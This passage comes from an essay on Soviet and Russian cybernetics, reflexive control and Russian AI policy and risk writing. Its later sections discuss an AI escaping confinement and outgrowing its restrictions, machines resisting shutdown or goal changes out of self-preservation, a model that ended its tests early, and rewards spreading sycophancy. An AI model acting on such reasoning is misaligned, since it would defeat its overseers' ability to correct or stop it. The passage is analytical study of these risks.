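Thomas describes an incident from October 1993, when members of parliament were occupying the Russian White House in defiance of President Yeltsin. In his account, police let demonstrators overrun one of their communications posts. Two senior officers then staged a radio conversation about storming the building, in which one repeatedly said to get "the Chechen" and kill him if necessary. The speaker of the parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, was a Chechen. Within minutes he and Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason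 to act against them.

Thomas heard this from an Interior Ministry lieutenant. Even if every detail is right, the two leaders might have acted the same way without the broadcast, because they were under siege with an angry crowd outside.

The other cases have similar problems. Soviet authorities paraded fake missiles in front of foreign attachés, hoping to lead Western scientists into futile research, but Thomas gives no example of a scientist who was misled. Some Russians believe that the United States used reflexive control against them by announcing a missile defence programme to lure the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Yugoslav decoys in Kosovo did draw NATO fire, which is better evidence, but an army can build decoys without a theory of reflexive control.

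These cases make it plausible that deception works, but they do not show that Lefebvre's theory helps anyone deceive better. A test would need to compare officers who used the theory with officers who relied on experience. De Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, thinks that parts of the theory could improve the analysis of strategic behaviour, but her article is an exploratory literature review and does not make this comparison.

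### The algebra of conscience

Lefebvre wanted psychology to have models like those of physics. In a 2013 interview, *Космизм рефлексии Лефевра*, he recalled that he began by drawing little men. The first little man stood for a person, a second inside the first one's head stood for the person's unconscious image of himself, and a third inside the second one's head stood for his conscious image of himself. He then replaced the drawings with algebra.

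His book *Algebra of Conscience* appeared in 1982. In it Lefebvre described two ethical systems mathematically, one dominant in the West and the other in the Soviet Union. He used Boolean algebra, in which every quantity is either 1 or 0. Let 1 stand for good and 0 for evil. Boolean multiplication gives 1 only if both quantities are 1, while addition gives 1 if at least one of them is. So

good × evil = 1 × 0 = 0, and good + evil = 1 + 0 = 1.

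The Western system treats combining good with evil as multiplication, which gives evil, while the Soviet system treats it as addition, which gives good. This means that Westerners reject bad means to a good end and Soviet people accept them.

Lefebvre also connected this to how people treat opponents. He wrote a person's picture of a situation as an exponent, using an operation that *Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games* (2011) adopts for group decisions:

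*a*<sup>*W*</sup> = *a* + not-*W*

Here *a* is the person and *W* is the situation as he sees it. The result is 1 if the person is good to begin with or recognises the situation as bad. A person with *a* = 0 might see himself as good (1) and his opponent as evil (0). If he multiplies the two images, *W* is 0 and the result is 1. If he adds them, *W* is 1 and the result is 0. Multiplication therefore raises his moral standing. Because it represents compromise with the opponent in the Western system and confrontation in the Soviet system, the Western system ranks compromisers higher and the Soviet system ranks fighters higher.

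Lefebvre's algebra uses one assumption to derive two attitudes toward compromise with an enemy. People who accept bad means would despise such compromise, and people who reject bad means would respect it. But the algebra cannot show that any real society follows either rule, because Lefebvre decided which operation stood for compromise in which country.

In *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition*, Umpleby gives examples of the character types that follow from the theory. A Western hero, like Abraham Lincoln, thinks well of himself and is willing to compromise. A Soviet hero, like Stalin, thinks well of himself and confronts others. Khrushchev counts as a philistine because he compromised with Kennedy over Cuba. Such examples are easy to find once one knows the theory, and some don't fit well. Lefebvre said that President Carter looked weak to the Soviets when he kissed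 Brezhnev in Vienna, but Brezhnev was famous for kissing other leaders.

In the 2013 interview Lefebvre conceded that his early algebraic model had no predictive power. He later linked it to behaviour through choices between a positive and a negative option. *One Form of Successive Approximation Method and Choice Problem* sets out this later model, in which the probability of choosing the positive option is

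*X* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *x*<sub>2</sub>)*x*<sub>3</sub>

where *x*<sub>1</sub> is how far the world pushes the person towards the positive option, *x*<sub>2</sub> is how far he expects it to, and *x*<sub>3</sub> is how far he intends to choose it. Suppose the world pushes him towards good half the time and he always intends good. If he expects the push half the time, he chooses good 75 per cent of the time. If he always expects it, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Misplaced trust makes his intention useless, which is close to what A relied on at the bridge. The same paper calls Lefebvre's justification for the model appealing but not "entirely sound and bullet-proof".

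Lefebvre's late work also bears on whether a machine can have goals. He found that he could describe the choices of pigeons and rats better without assuming that they were trying to maximise anything. He also argued that every body warmer than absolute zero is in some sense animate, though he doubted that every animate body has a goal. A computer would then be animate, like any ordinary object, but would not necessarily have goals.

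### The survey

Lefebvre tested his two systems with a questionnaire. UC Irvine's *The United States and Soviet Union Are Separated by Something More* (1982), a press release from his university, reports the answers of 62 Americans and 84 recent Soviet emigrants:

| Statement | Americans who agreed | Soviet emigrants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor should hide a cancer diagnosis to reduce the patient's suffering | 8% | 89% |
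| A criminal can get a harsher punishment than the law requires if it may deter others | 11.5% | 84.5% |
| One may give false evidence to keep an innocent person out of jail | 19.9% | 65% |
| One may send a close friend a cheat sheet in a competitive exam | 8% | 62% |

The margins of error are about 7 to 10 percentage points and the smallest gap is 45, so chance does not explain the result. Lefebvre also asked about the opposite of each statement, a sensible precaution against people who agree with whatever they read. Ninety per cent of the Americans and 37.5 per cent of the emigrants agreed that one must not send the cheat sheet.

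Among the emigrants, 84.5 per cent accepted harsher punishment, but 28 per cent agreed that it was wrong. If the same people answered both versions, at least one in eight agreed with both. That is too few to account for the gap, but it suggests that some answers were not firm convictions.

A second table in the release covers both halves of the theory. Its margins of error imply samples of about 90 Americans and 110 Soviet respondents. In the table, 24.1 per cent of the Americans and 73.6 per cent of the Soviet respondents said that a good person in conflict with an insolent one would not seek a compromise. Similarly, 24.7 per cent of the Americans and 55.4 per cent of the Soviet respondents approved of a rescue commander who refused to negotiate with two hijackers. These answers fit the prediction, but with only two groups, any two attitudes that differ between them will appear to go together.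 A better test would check whether the individuals who accepted bad means also rejected compromise.

The questions are also leading. Most give a good reason for the bad act, such as sparing a patient's suffering, and none mentions a drawback. The answers may also reflect custom more than ethics. CancerNetwork's *Russia Is Taking First Steps to Deliver Its Health-Care System* describes a Soviet tradition of protecting patients from the knowledge of a fatal illness, so the emigrants may have been describing what doctors did. Western doctors used to do the same, and Jotkowitz, Glick and colleagues report in *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World* that Western practice reversed only in recent decades.

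Americans also disagree about whether to tell patients they have cancer. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over in Los Angeles, and 87 per cent of European Americans but only 47 per cent of Korean Americans thought a patient should be told of a diagnosis of metastatic cancer. Answers to the question about false evidence presumably depend on how often the courts jail innocent people, which Soviet emigrants had reason to expect.

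The emigrants were also an unusual sample because they had chosen to leave. They may have trusted Soviet institutions less than those who stayed, and so been more willing to break rules. They may equally have been closer to Western views, in which case Lefebvre underestimated the gap. He could not have polled freely in the Soviet Union in 1982, but the sample still cannot support the release's conclusions about the general population and its leaders.

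The nearest thing to a replication is an informal one by Umpleby, who told conference audiences about two castles threatened by a dragon. One castle's hero goes out with open arms, the other's with sword and shield, and the dragon burns both. Umpleby found that the closer he was to Moscow, the more people preferred to live in the second castle. He gives no numbers, and his one exception fits the theory poorly, because nearly everyone at the Pentagon also preferred the second castle. This suggests that a person's job may matter as much as their country.

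Umpleby also writes that both governments used the theory at the highest level while the Soviet Union was collapsing, but he doesn't say which decisions it changed. He advises negotiators who despise compromise to each announce what they will never accept. Whatever nobody has ruled out then becomes the agreement.

### Moiseev and the limits of control

The applied mathematician Nikita Moiseev (1917–2000) started from the planners' perspective and thought of economic management as a kind of autopilot, in which people choose a course and a control system keeps the economy on it. He later concluded that nobody could control a society so completely, because its members have their own aims, and that people could at best guide its development. Rindzevičiūtė traces how he turned from Soviet policy science to the government of the biosphere, the Earth's whole living environment.

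The title of a lecture that Moiseev published in 1993, "On the mechanisms of society's self-organisation and the place of reason in its development", sums up the change. In this view, reason has a place in society's development but no longer controls it. Moiseev also had larger dangers in mind than a bad plan. In the 1980s his colleagues at the Academy's Computing Centre modelled the climate after a nuclear war, and he helped to get global problems such as carbon dioxide emissions into the Party's long-term plans.

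Moiseev called for an "ecological imperative", a set of limits that humanity must never cross. This avoids some of the trouble that TsEMI had with its objective function, since people who want different things can still agree to prevent a nuclear winter. But somebody has to calculate the limits and persuade governments to respect them. Moiseev looked mainly to science for the calculation. In December 1994 he presented "sustainable development" to Russia's high ecological council as a strategy for a period of transition, but he did so as an adviser with no power to set policy.

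### Lepskiy and the distributed observer

Vladimir Lepskiy, a psychologist at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy, edited the journal *Reflexive Processes and Control*, founded in 2001. Thomas reports that Lepskiy hoped to turn reflexive control from a weapon into a means of partnership between Russia and America. *Recent developments in cybernetics from cognition to social systems* (2019) describes the wider Russian effort to build a general theory of purposeful systems that develop themselves.

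In *Evolution of cybernetics* (2017), Lepskiy distinguishes three orders of cybernetics by the observer's position. In first-order cybernetics the observer is outside the system, like an engineer controlling a furnace. In second-order cybernetics the observer is part of it, like a manager whose opinion of his staff changes how they work. In third-order cybernetics, Lepskiy's own proposal, the observer is distributed among all the participants in what he calls a self-developing reflexive-active environment. Nobody controls this environment from outside, and people can only shape the conditions in which participants think about and change what they are doing.

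Lepskiy's *Philosophical-Methodological Basis for the Formation of Third-Order Cybernetics* (2018) presents this idea, which sounds like self-government, as a way to improve state administration through a network of "situational centres", where officials gather information and prepare decisions. If those officials decide whose views enter the network, the observer is distributed mainly among officials. *An agenda for ontological cybernetics and social responsibility* (2020), which Lepskiy wrote with Raúl Espejo, who had worked on Stafford Beer's project in Chile, gives weight to this kind of concern and proposes methods for strengthening social responsibility. The two men and Igor Perko also wrote a 2021 manifesto for the World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics (WOSC), in which the main danger is that humanity responds too slowly to global threats, rather than a tyrant or a disobedient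 machine.

### Novikov's organisations

Dmitry Novikov, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, continued Burkov and Lerner's work on incentives for honest reporting. His theory of organisations kept a centre, such as a company's management, that wants something from agents with their own interests. The centre can change who belongs to the organisation, how it is structured, what its rules allow, what it pays for, and what its members know.

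Control through what people know is a more formal version of Lefebvre's idea. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (2018) defines a reflexive game as one in which agents act on a hierarchy of beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs. It distinguishes reflexion about what others know from reflexion about what they will do. In his lectures, *Теория рефлексивных игр*, Novikov also asks how many steps of this reasoning are worthwhile. In the example of the two bridges, the answers begin to repeat after two steps, so further reasoning adds no new move.

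The lectures treat an equilibrium's stability and its truth as separate matters. Suppose a director tells two salesmen that demand is weak. Each makes only a few calls, sales come in low, and both men see exactly what they expected. Even if demand was strong all along, they have no reason to question the belief. Feedback normally corrects errors, but here the salesmen act on the error and so produce the low sales that seem to confirm it.

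Novikov studies manipulation, such as an agent giving a false report to get an easier plan, and mechanisms that resist it. These mechanisms protect the centre from its agents. Where management controls staff by choosing what they believe, the staff also need protection from management, but they cannot provide it themselves because the method works only if they don't know about it.

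## Russian state policy and Russian writing on AI risk since 1991

Lepskiy and Novikov continued Soviet work on control inside the Academy of Sciences, but the Russian government's AI policy came mainly from a fear of depending on foreigners. Russia had no national AI strategy until 2019. A 2020 law set up an experimental regime for AI in Moscow, but permanent national legislation on AI followed only in 2026. Russian authors outside government worried about a wider range of dangers, and a few took seriously the possibility of a machine that people could no longer stop.

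### The strategy and the ethics code

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. His decree called for faster development of AI, more research, and better access to information and computing power. The strategy's principles included protecting citizens' rights, preventing people from deliberately using AI to cause harm, and giving preference to Russian technology. It also set a long-term research aim of developing "strong" AI, which could handle many kinds of task as a person does. The strategy acknowledged that success might have bad consequences but attributed these to the accompanying social and technological changes, a description that fits unemployment better than loss of control over AI.

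Putin amended the strategy on 15 February 2024, after sanctions had cut Russia off from many foreign chips. The new version listed restrictions by "unfriendly" states among the country's difficulties. It also defined "trusted" AI as technology that cannot harm people or damage the interests of society and the state. The definition includes no rule for cases where protecting people conflicts with protecting those interests.

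The voluntary ethics code that large Russian companies signed in October 2021 deals with loss of control more directly. Its section on systems that repeatedly improve themselves calls for developers to cooperate in preventing threats from strong AI and for the state to supervise the use of such systems. Signatories also agree not to hand responsible moral choices to a machine. A person or an organisation must always answer for the results, and people should be able to cancel a system's important decisions where this is reasonable. The code covers only civilian AI and is not legally binding.

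### Foreign models and Russian culture

Putin told schoolchildren on 1 September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At a Moscow conference on 24 November 2023, he complained that Western search engines and generative models often ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture because their makers had trained them on Western data for a Western market. He called a foreign monopoly of such systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. On 19 November 2025, he argued that language models shape how people see the world, so depending on foreign ones threatened Russia's values as well as its technology.

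Putin has also spoken about uncontrolled AI, but as a problem for later. In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he compared AI with nuclear weapons and said he expected governments to agree on limits once they felt threatened. In February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI. Its stated purpose was to make state policy on developing and introducing the technology more effective, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reports that he again stressed competitiveness and technological independence at a Kremlin meeting that April.

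The complaint about culture has some basis, since a model trained mostly on English text will probably know Russian literature less well. Training on more Russian books would help. The government has instead chosen to check whether models conform to officially approved values.

### The law of 2026

The government's first bill was much broader than the law that followed. The version published on 18 March covered AI systems from development to use, according to *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) by the law firm BGP Litigation. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the presidential council on civil legislation criticised this version. By June the drafters had dropped compulsory labelling of AI content and left liability for AI output to later regulations, changes that www1.ru covered under the headline *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).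 In *Закон об ИИ признает, что искусственный интеллект может быть лучше человека* (2026), the legal scholar Elena Butaeva counted eight substantial articles that had been cut. She objected that the remaining text set out the legal position of developers and a few duties of website owners, but no longer mentioned users.

The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July and Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September, and most of developers' duties will follow on 1 March 2027. The law applies to large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties.

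The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, both of which need a Russian developer and Russian data centres. Only national models may include open components from abroad. Dmitry Goncharuk (2026) reports in *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* that a digital ministry official gave YandexGPT and GigaChat, the models of Russia's two best-known AI developers, as examples of the two categories. The government may reserve whole sectors for sovereign and national models. Organisations in those sectors can keep using other models until September 2032 if they already had them in March 2027 and process their data in Russia.

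Both kinds of model must also conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of November 2022 lists these values, including patriotism, mercy, collectivism, a strong family, and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The government has not yet decided how to verify that a model conforms. A contributor to the Russian software forum linux.org.ru found it odd that officials would have to certify the morality of a set of numbers. Officials could test a model's answers instead, but values such as mercy and service to the fatherland can conflict, and somebody would have to decide which counts for more. TsEMI's economists had the same difficulty with their objective function.

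A values test of this kind is also a poor measure of the risk of loss of control, because the examiners would be checking the model's opinions and not its conduct. A model can give patriotic answers to every question and still delete a hospital's records while pursuing a task.

### Who is to decide

Under the law's definition, a foundation model makes decisions or forecasts "for targets set by a human operator", in the translation given by Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). This is close to the tool view. But the bill that deputies passed at first reading also described AI as able to teach itself and find solutions without an algorithm fixed in advance, a phrase the drafters took from the 2019 strategy. Borshchev and colleagues had divided the work the same way in 1960, with people supplying the general criteria and the machine working out what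 to do. The law's definition doesn't cover a model that comes to pursue targets its operator didn't set.

Most of the law's provisions on authority divide powers among the president, the government, ministries, state corporations and the central bank. The bill also let federal laws and presidential acts set special rules for defence, state security, police investigations, public order and state administration. In some of these areas, a faulty system could do the most damage and outsiders would be least likely to find out.

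According to the Duma's announcement, its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said after the vote that the Duma was keeping *kontrol'* for itself, meaning that it would check the government's regulations. He promised that deputies would return to the law's main provisions before the end of 2026.

A separate draft law on the safe use of AI, which appeared in October, offers ordinary people more. Bogdan Bobrov (2026) reports in *Закон для нейросети* that it would require human review of significant decisions made by AI, let people refuse to deal with a machine in certain cases, and create a register of trusted systems. The draft is only an expert proposal. Meanwhile, the digital ministry was preparing six decrees to add detail to the law already in force.

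Bobrov also interviewed people in the industry. Denis Astafyev, an entrepreneur, argued that developers of medical AI should record its failures and test it again after major changes, and that a person must be able to check its results and stop an error. He saw no need for such rules for a program that makes greeting cards. Valentin Malykh, who leads language-model development at a subsidiary of the telecoms company MTS, doubted that lawmakers could keep up. He said new leading models were appearing every week, while an average bill had taken about half a year to pass. If he is right, a rule that names particular capabilities will be out of date by the time it passes, though a requirement that a person be able to stop the system might not be.

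### Turchin and Smolin

Alexey Turchin has probably written more systematically about human extinction through AI than any other Russian author. He translated essays by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom into Russian, and in 2018 he published *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* with the American engineer David Denkenberger.

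They sorted several dozen catastrophes by how capable the AI would be at the time. A fairly limited system could cause a disaster before it could improve itself. A system that was improving itself might do great harm to escape confinement. One that had taken over might pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, or a well-meant goal with a flaw in it. It might also stop working after people had come to depend on it, because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem it could not solve. They concluded that no single safety measure would work at every level of capability.

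The last case, which involves neither hostility nor a struggle for power, resembles the danger in Anatoly Kitov's plan for a shared computer network, which the army would have taken back at the start of a war. But Turchin's framework comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the resemblance is not evidence that he took it from Soviet cybernetics.

Turchin and Denkenberger also argued that a self-improving AI would have reason to acquire military power whatever its final goal, because it would expect rivals. That makes competition between states a source of danger in itself. Putin drew nearly the opposite lesson from this competition, concluding that Russia must not fall behind.

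Vladimir Smolin, a researcher at the Academy's Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics, introduced similar ideas to readers of a Russian philosophy journal. *The Prospects of the Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity* (Smolin, 2020) reviews *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark. The book opens with an imaginary team that builds an AI better than people at every intellectual task. The team keeps the AI off the internet and filters everything it asks for and receives. But after the AI has rewritten its own program, the team can no longer read the code, and both the team and the AI know the work would go faster without the restrictions.

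Smolin then set out Tegmark's reasons for expecting such a system to resist control. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so it would seek both even if nobody told it to. Curiosity might also eventually change its original goal. Tegmark thought human ethics offered little protection, since people rarely apply their own ethics to other species.

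Smolin agreed that the problem was important but did not accept all of Tegmark's reasoning. Tegmark defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals, and also described lifeless matter as having goals because it tends towards states of low energy. Smolin pointed out that a galaxy settling into such a state would then count as intelligent. Thermostats had long raised the same problem on a smaller scale. He also thought that the risk of humanity destroying itself within ten years deserved more attention than settling distant galaxies.

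Smolin's review ends by calling for the strictest control over machines that improve themselves. It also endorses the principle that people should create superintelligence only for the good of all humanity, not for one state or organisation. The 2026 law, with its sovereign models, takes a different approach. Smolin refers to Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers but not to any Soviet cyberneticist, although Borshchev and colleagues had suggested self-preservation as a machine's criterion sixty years earlier.

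### AI as a problem of culture

Two other Keldysh researchers, Tatiana Akhromeeva and Georgy Malinetsky, wrote *Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem* (2020) with Sergei Posashkov of the government's Financial University. They were less worried about a superintelligence than about people who hand important decisions to a primitive AI to escape responsibility. They compared such an AI to the pig's head that the boys worship in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*.

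Nuclear war was the paper's gravest example. Since the Cuban missile crisis, the two sides' leaders had relied on a direct line that gave them time to talk. If each side used AI because it was faster, the machines might exchange millions of messages before either leader picked up the phone. The paper quoted Stanisław Lem's remark that unbelievably fast systems also make mistakes unbelievably fast.

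They added a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show that calculation cannot settle such questions. Two suspects each get three years in prison if both deny a crime, and one year if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets five years and the other goes free. Calculation can tell a suspect what to do here, though the authors claimed it could not. Denying is always better for him, since he gets three years instead of five if the other denies, and none instead of one if the other confesses. But if both deny, each serves three years when he could have served one. This supports the authors' worry better than their own conclusion does, because two computers that calculate perfectly could still produce the result that is worse for both sides.

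The authors see culture as a system of limits that people accept without being able to derive them. Nobody can prove "thou shalt not kill" by arithmetic, and killing sometimes benefits the killer. They therefore wanted culture to determine what people may hand over to AI and what they must keep for themselves. They also claimed that conscience regulates Russian civilisation while law regulates the West. But conscience did not stop Soviet managers from sending in false reports, and it is especially risky to rely on the conscience of an official who wants to avoid responsibility.

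These three show the clearest textual link with cybernetics of the writers discussed here. They trace AI to it and cite Wiener's prediction about automation and labour, including the call for a different society that "Materialist" had left out. They also recall that researchers at their institute worked with Mikhail Botvinnik to teach computers to think like chess masters, and lost to American graduate students who relied on the machine's speed. But when they insist that the mind is not a machine, they cite Kurt Gödel and the physicist Roger Penrose and do not mention Kolmogorov, who had answered a similar argument in 1961.

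Religious critics worry more about central power than about machines with their own aims. In a Christmas interview in January 2019, Patriarch Kirill of Moscow described the Antichrist as a person at the head of the worldwide network who controls the whole human race. He concluded that the world should not have a single centre, at least in the foreseeable future. Kirill feared that such a centre would work, unlike Varshavsky and Pospelov, who had argued against one because they thought it would fail.

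### Ashkinazi against fear

Leonid Ashkinazi, a physics teacher and magazine editor, considers most fear of AI childish. In *Искусственный – это естественно*, Ashkinazi (2025) argues that people want a powerful machine to do everything for them and also to obey without question, and that they become afraid when they sense these wishes may conflict. He says they then imagine that AI will behave as badly as people do, although it has not lived through the violent history that made people behave that way.

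He makes fun of a critic's scenario in which a driverless car, to protect its owner, refuses to take him to an opposition rally and drives him out of town. He asks why not lock everyone in their homes. But he also proposes to stop an AI from learning evil from human history by giving it a criterion that counts victims, over perhaps two generations, as a minus. A machine that tried only to reduce the number of victims might well lock everyone in their homes. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn's 1960s plan for machines that would preserve their masters did not rule this out either.

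Ashkinazi also answers the worry that robot police would carry out orders that human police might refuse. He replies that the danger here comes from the people giving the orders, and that millions of people have carried out terrible orders without qualms. Both points are true, but some people do refuse, and robot police would remove that limit on power, as the Soviet critics of 1950 had warned.

His main argument is that danger arises only where two parties need the same resource. People and programs share computing time, so the one real danger he sees is that programs will become busy with their own affairs and stop serving people. He expects this to happen gradually enough for people to adapt. If it happens fast, he takes comfort that people set up nature reserves for other species, and hopes the one for humans will have internet access.

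Smolin's review suggests a flaw in this argument. Computers also need electricity, metal, land and money, which people need too, so the two could come into conflict over much more than Ashkinazi allows. Ashkinazi's own suggestion for giving AI human-like goals would add to the possible conflicts. He imagines releasing many different programs and letting them charge for their services and spend the income on improving and reproducing themselves. Programs that survived this competition would have a history of their own, and Ashkinazi could no longer say that they had no reason to behave like people.

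Ashkinazi has a personal connection with Soviet cybernetics. He dedicated the essay to Mikhail Bongard, organiser of the Komarovo winter school, whose seminars at Moscow University he had attended. He had hoped to become Bongard's student, but Bongard died in the mountains that summer. In the essay, Ashkinazi praises Bongard's visual puzzles for pattern-recognition programs but does not base his case against fear on them.

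Russian writers on AI risk since 1991 refer to Lem more often than to Bongard or Glushkov. Ashkinazi cites one of his stories twice, and Akhromeeva and colleagues treat one of his satires as a prophecy. Kolmogorov, Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov had also drawn on him. The subject seems to have survived past 1991 more through fiction than through the technical literature.

### Ukraine

Glushkov's institute in Kyiv still bears his name, but Ukraine has taken its approach to AI law mainly from the European Union. In 2023 its digital ministry chose to begin with voluntary tools that would prepare companies for a later law modelled on the EU's AI Act. That act classifies AI systems by the harm they could do and requires that people be able to oversee and stop the high-risk ones. In a 2026 survey of AI laws around the world, the Ukrainian parliament's researchers began with the EU and its member states.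 The Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, also published a companion paper in 2026. Called *Parliamentary Study on the Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, it compares international standards and foreign practice with Ukraine's own approach.

Ukraine is also concerned about depending on foreign models, and is developing a national language model that will handle Ukrainian well and keep sensitive data in the country. In late 2025, however, the developers chose Google's open model Gemma as its base, which Russian law would not allow for a sovereign model. An American component presumably worries Ukraine less than it worries Moscow, because Ukraine is defending itself against Russia with Western help.

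## Whether machines acquire aims that nobody gave them

Russia's 2026 law assumes that a human operator sets a foundation model's targets. Ernest Kolman had assumed much the same about automata in the 1960s, and most Soviet engineers came to agree with him. Many Western writers on AI safety disagree, expecting machines to acquire aims that nobody chose. But the view that machines are only tools also had a strong American defender, who published his case in 1960, the year Andryushchenko answered her three critics in *Filosofskie nauki*.

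### Wiener and Samuel

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. He argued that people can lose control of a machine even if they understand how it works, which many thought impossible. A fast machine may finish acting before its operators have worked out what it is doing. Wiener concluded that they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country is destroyed.

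In Wiener's account, a war machine pursues only the purpose people give it, and the danger is that they give it the wrong one.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, published a reply that September and called it a refutation. A machine has no will, Samuel wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He accepted that a machine might rewrite those rules or design a better machine, but only after a person had told it how. Kolman later said almost the same to Kolmogorov. Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Kolmogorov would hardly have objected to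 being assigned the second belief, since he saw nothing degrading in being a material system.

Samuel's own program is a good test of his claim. Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963, that such a program scores every legal move by combining considerations such as pieces kept, freedom to move and squares commanded, then picks the move with the highest score. Samuel supplied the list of considerations without knowing how much each should count, or even whether it was good or bad. The program learned this by playing, and after eight to ten hours it played better than he did. Samuel had chosen the aim of winning, but not what the program would value in a position along the way.

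Wiener asked in the same book whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil contends with God, although God made him and gave him all his powers. Wiener thought that God could lose such a game if he was very strong but not strictly all-powerful. This answers Samuel better than the 1960 article did, because a maker may be unable to control a machine even if everything in it comes from him.

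Samuel also made an exception, which his Soviet counterparts did not, for "neural nets", machines made of many simple elements that would learn by changing their connections. Nobody would know what the connections were, so the machines' behaviour would be unpredictable and possibly dangerous. He saw no threat yet, because the largest nets anyone could build were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. But he wrote that practical machines of this type would need a much closer look than he or Wiener had given them. Today's language models are neural networks. Kolman made a similar exception only for devices made of living cells, and the official Soviet definition of AI later left out statistical learning.

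### From better machines to self-preservation

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

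I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would certainly follow, but it might not, since each improvement could be harder to find than the one before. He also said little about what aims the machines would have. His argument matters to the tool view mainly because machines that design other machines add steps between a human purpose and the machine that acts on it. Samuel could still say that the original purpose came from a person, but nobody would be able to check.

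Later writers added a reason to expect trouble even if the purpose reaches the machine unchanged. They argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running and gain resources, which is the argument Smolin found in Tegmark's book. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it from 2012. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so after somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it a wish to survive and it feels no fear. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a robot with a new goal might not fetch the coffee. A machine that protects its goal would probably pass it on faithfully to its successors, but it would also resist anyone who tried to correct a mistake in that goal.

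Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of this a mathematical form in 2021. Suppose a machine can bring about any of ten outcomes. Nine require it to keep running, and the tenth happens if it lets people switch it off. If its goal ranks the outcomes at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the top-ranked one requires it to keep running. The more options a machine has while it runs, the larger the share of possible goals that are best met by running. But developers don't pick goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may not hold for the goals their machines end up with.

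This argument counters Andryushchenko's earlier claim that a machine has no needs because it doesn't disintegrate when it stops. Even without a metabolism, a machine can have a reason to keep running as long as it has something left to do. If the Western argument is right, Borshchev and his colleagues' machine could have tried to preserve itself even if they had left self-preservation out of its criteria.

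The argument applies only to a machine that understands its own situation. Kaissa, the Soviet chess program, would have lost any game in which somebody unplugged the computer, but it had no reason to prevent this because its model of the world contained only a chessboard. The machine must also have aims that extend some way into the future. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such machines.

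### What training selects

Language models now learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, the kind of reward-based training that taught OpenAI's model to end its tests early. Developers write the scoring rule, and the model develops habits they did not specify because those habits score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a video game. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The two habits earned exactly the same reward during training, so the reward could not favour the intended one.

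Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule for such side effects. Let *s* be 1 for an answer with some trait, such as flattery, and 0 for an answer without it. Let *ω* be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. Then

change in the share of answers with the trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

The right-hand side is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait.

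Suppose a model agrees with the user's hint in 40 per cent of its answers. It is right in 75 per cent of those answers and 50 per cent of the others, or 60 per cent overall. Training that rewards only correctness then raises the overall figure to 90 per cent, making every right answer 1.5 times as likely and every wrong answer a quarter as likely. The share of answers that agree with the hint rises from 40 to 47.5 per cent, although the reward never depended on agreement.

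In a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and answer, Soubki and colleagues found that an unrewarded trait spread when it tended to occur in good answers and declined when it tended to occur in poor ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with hints, and the equation closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the equation needs the probabilities after each training step as well as before, so developers can more easily use it to explain how a trait spread than to predict that one will.

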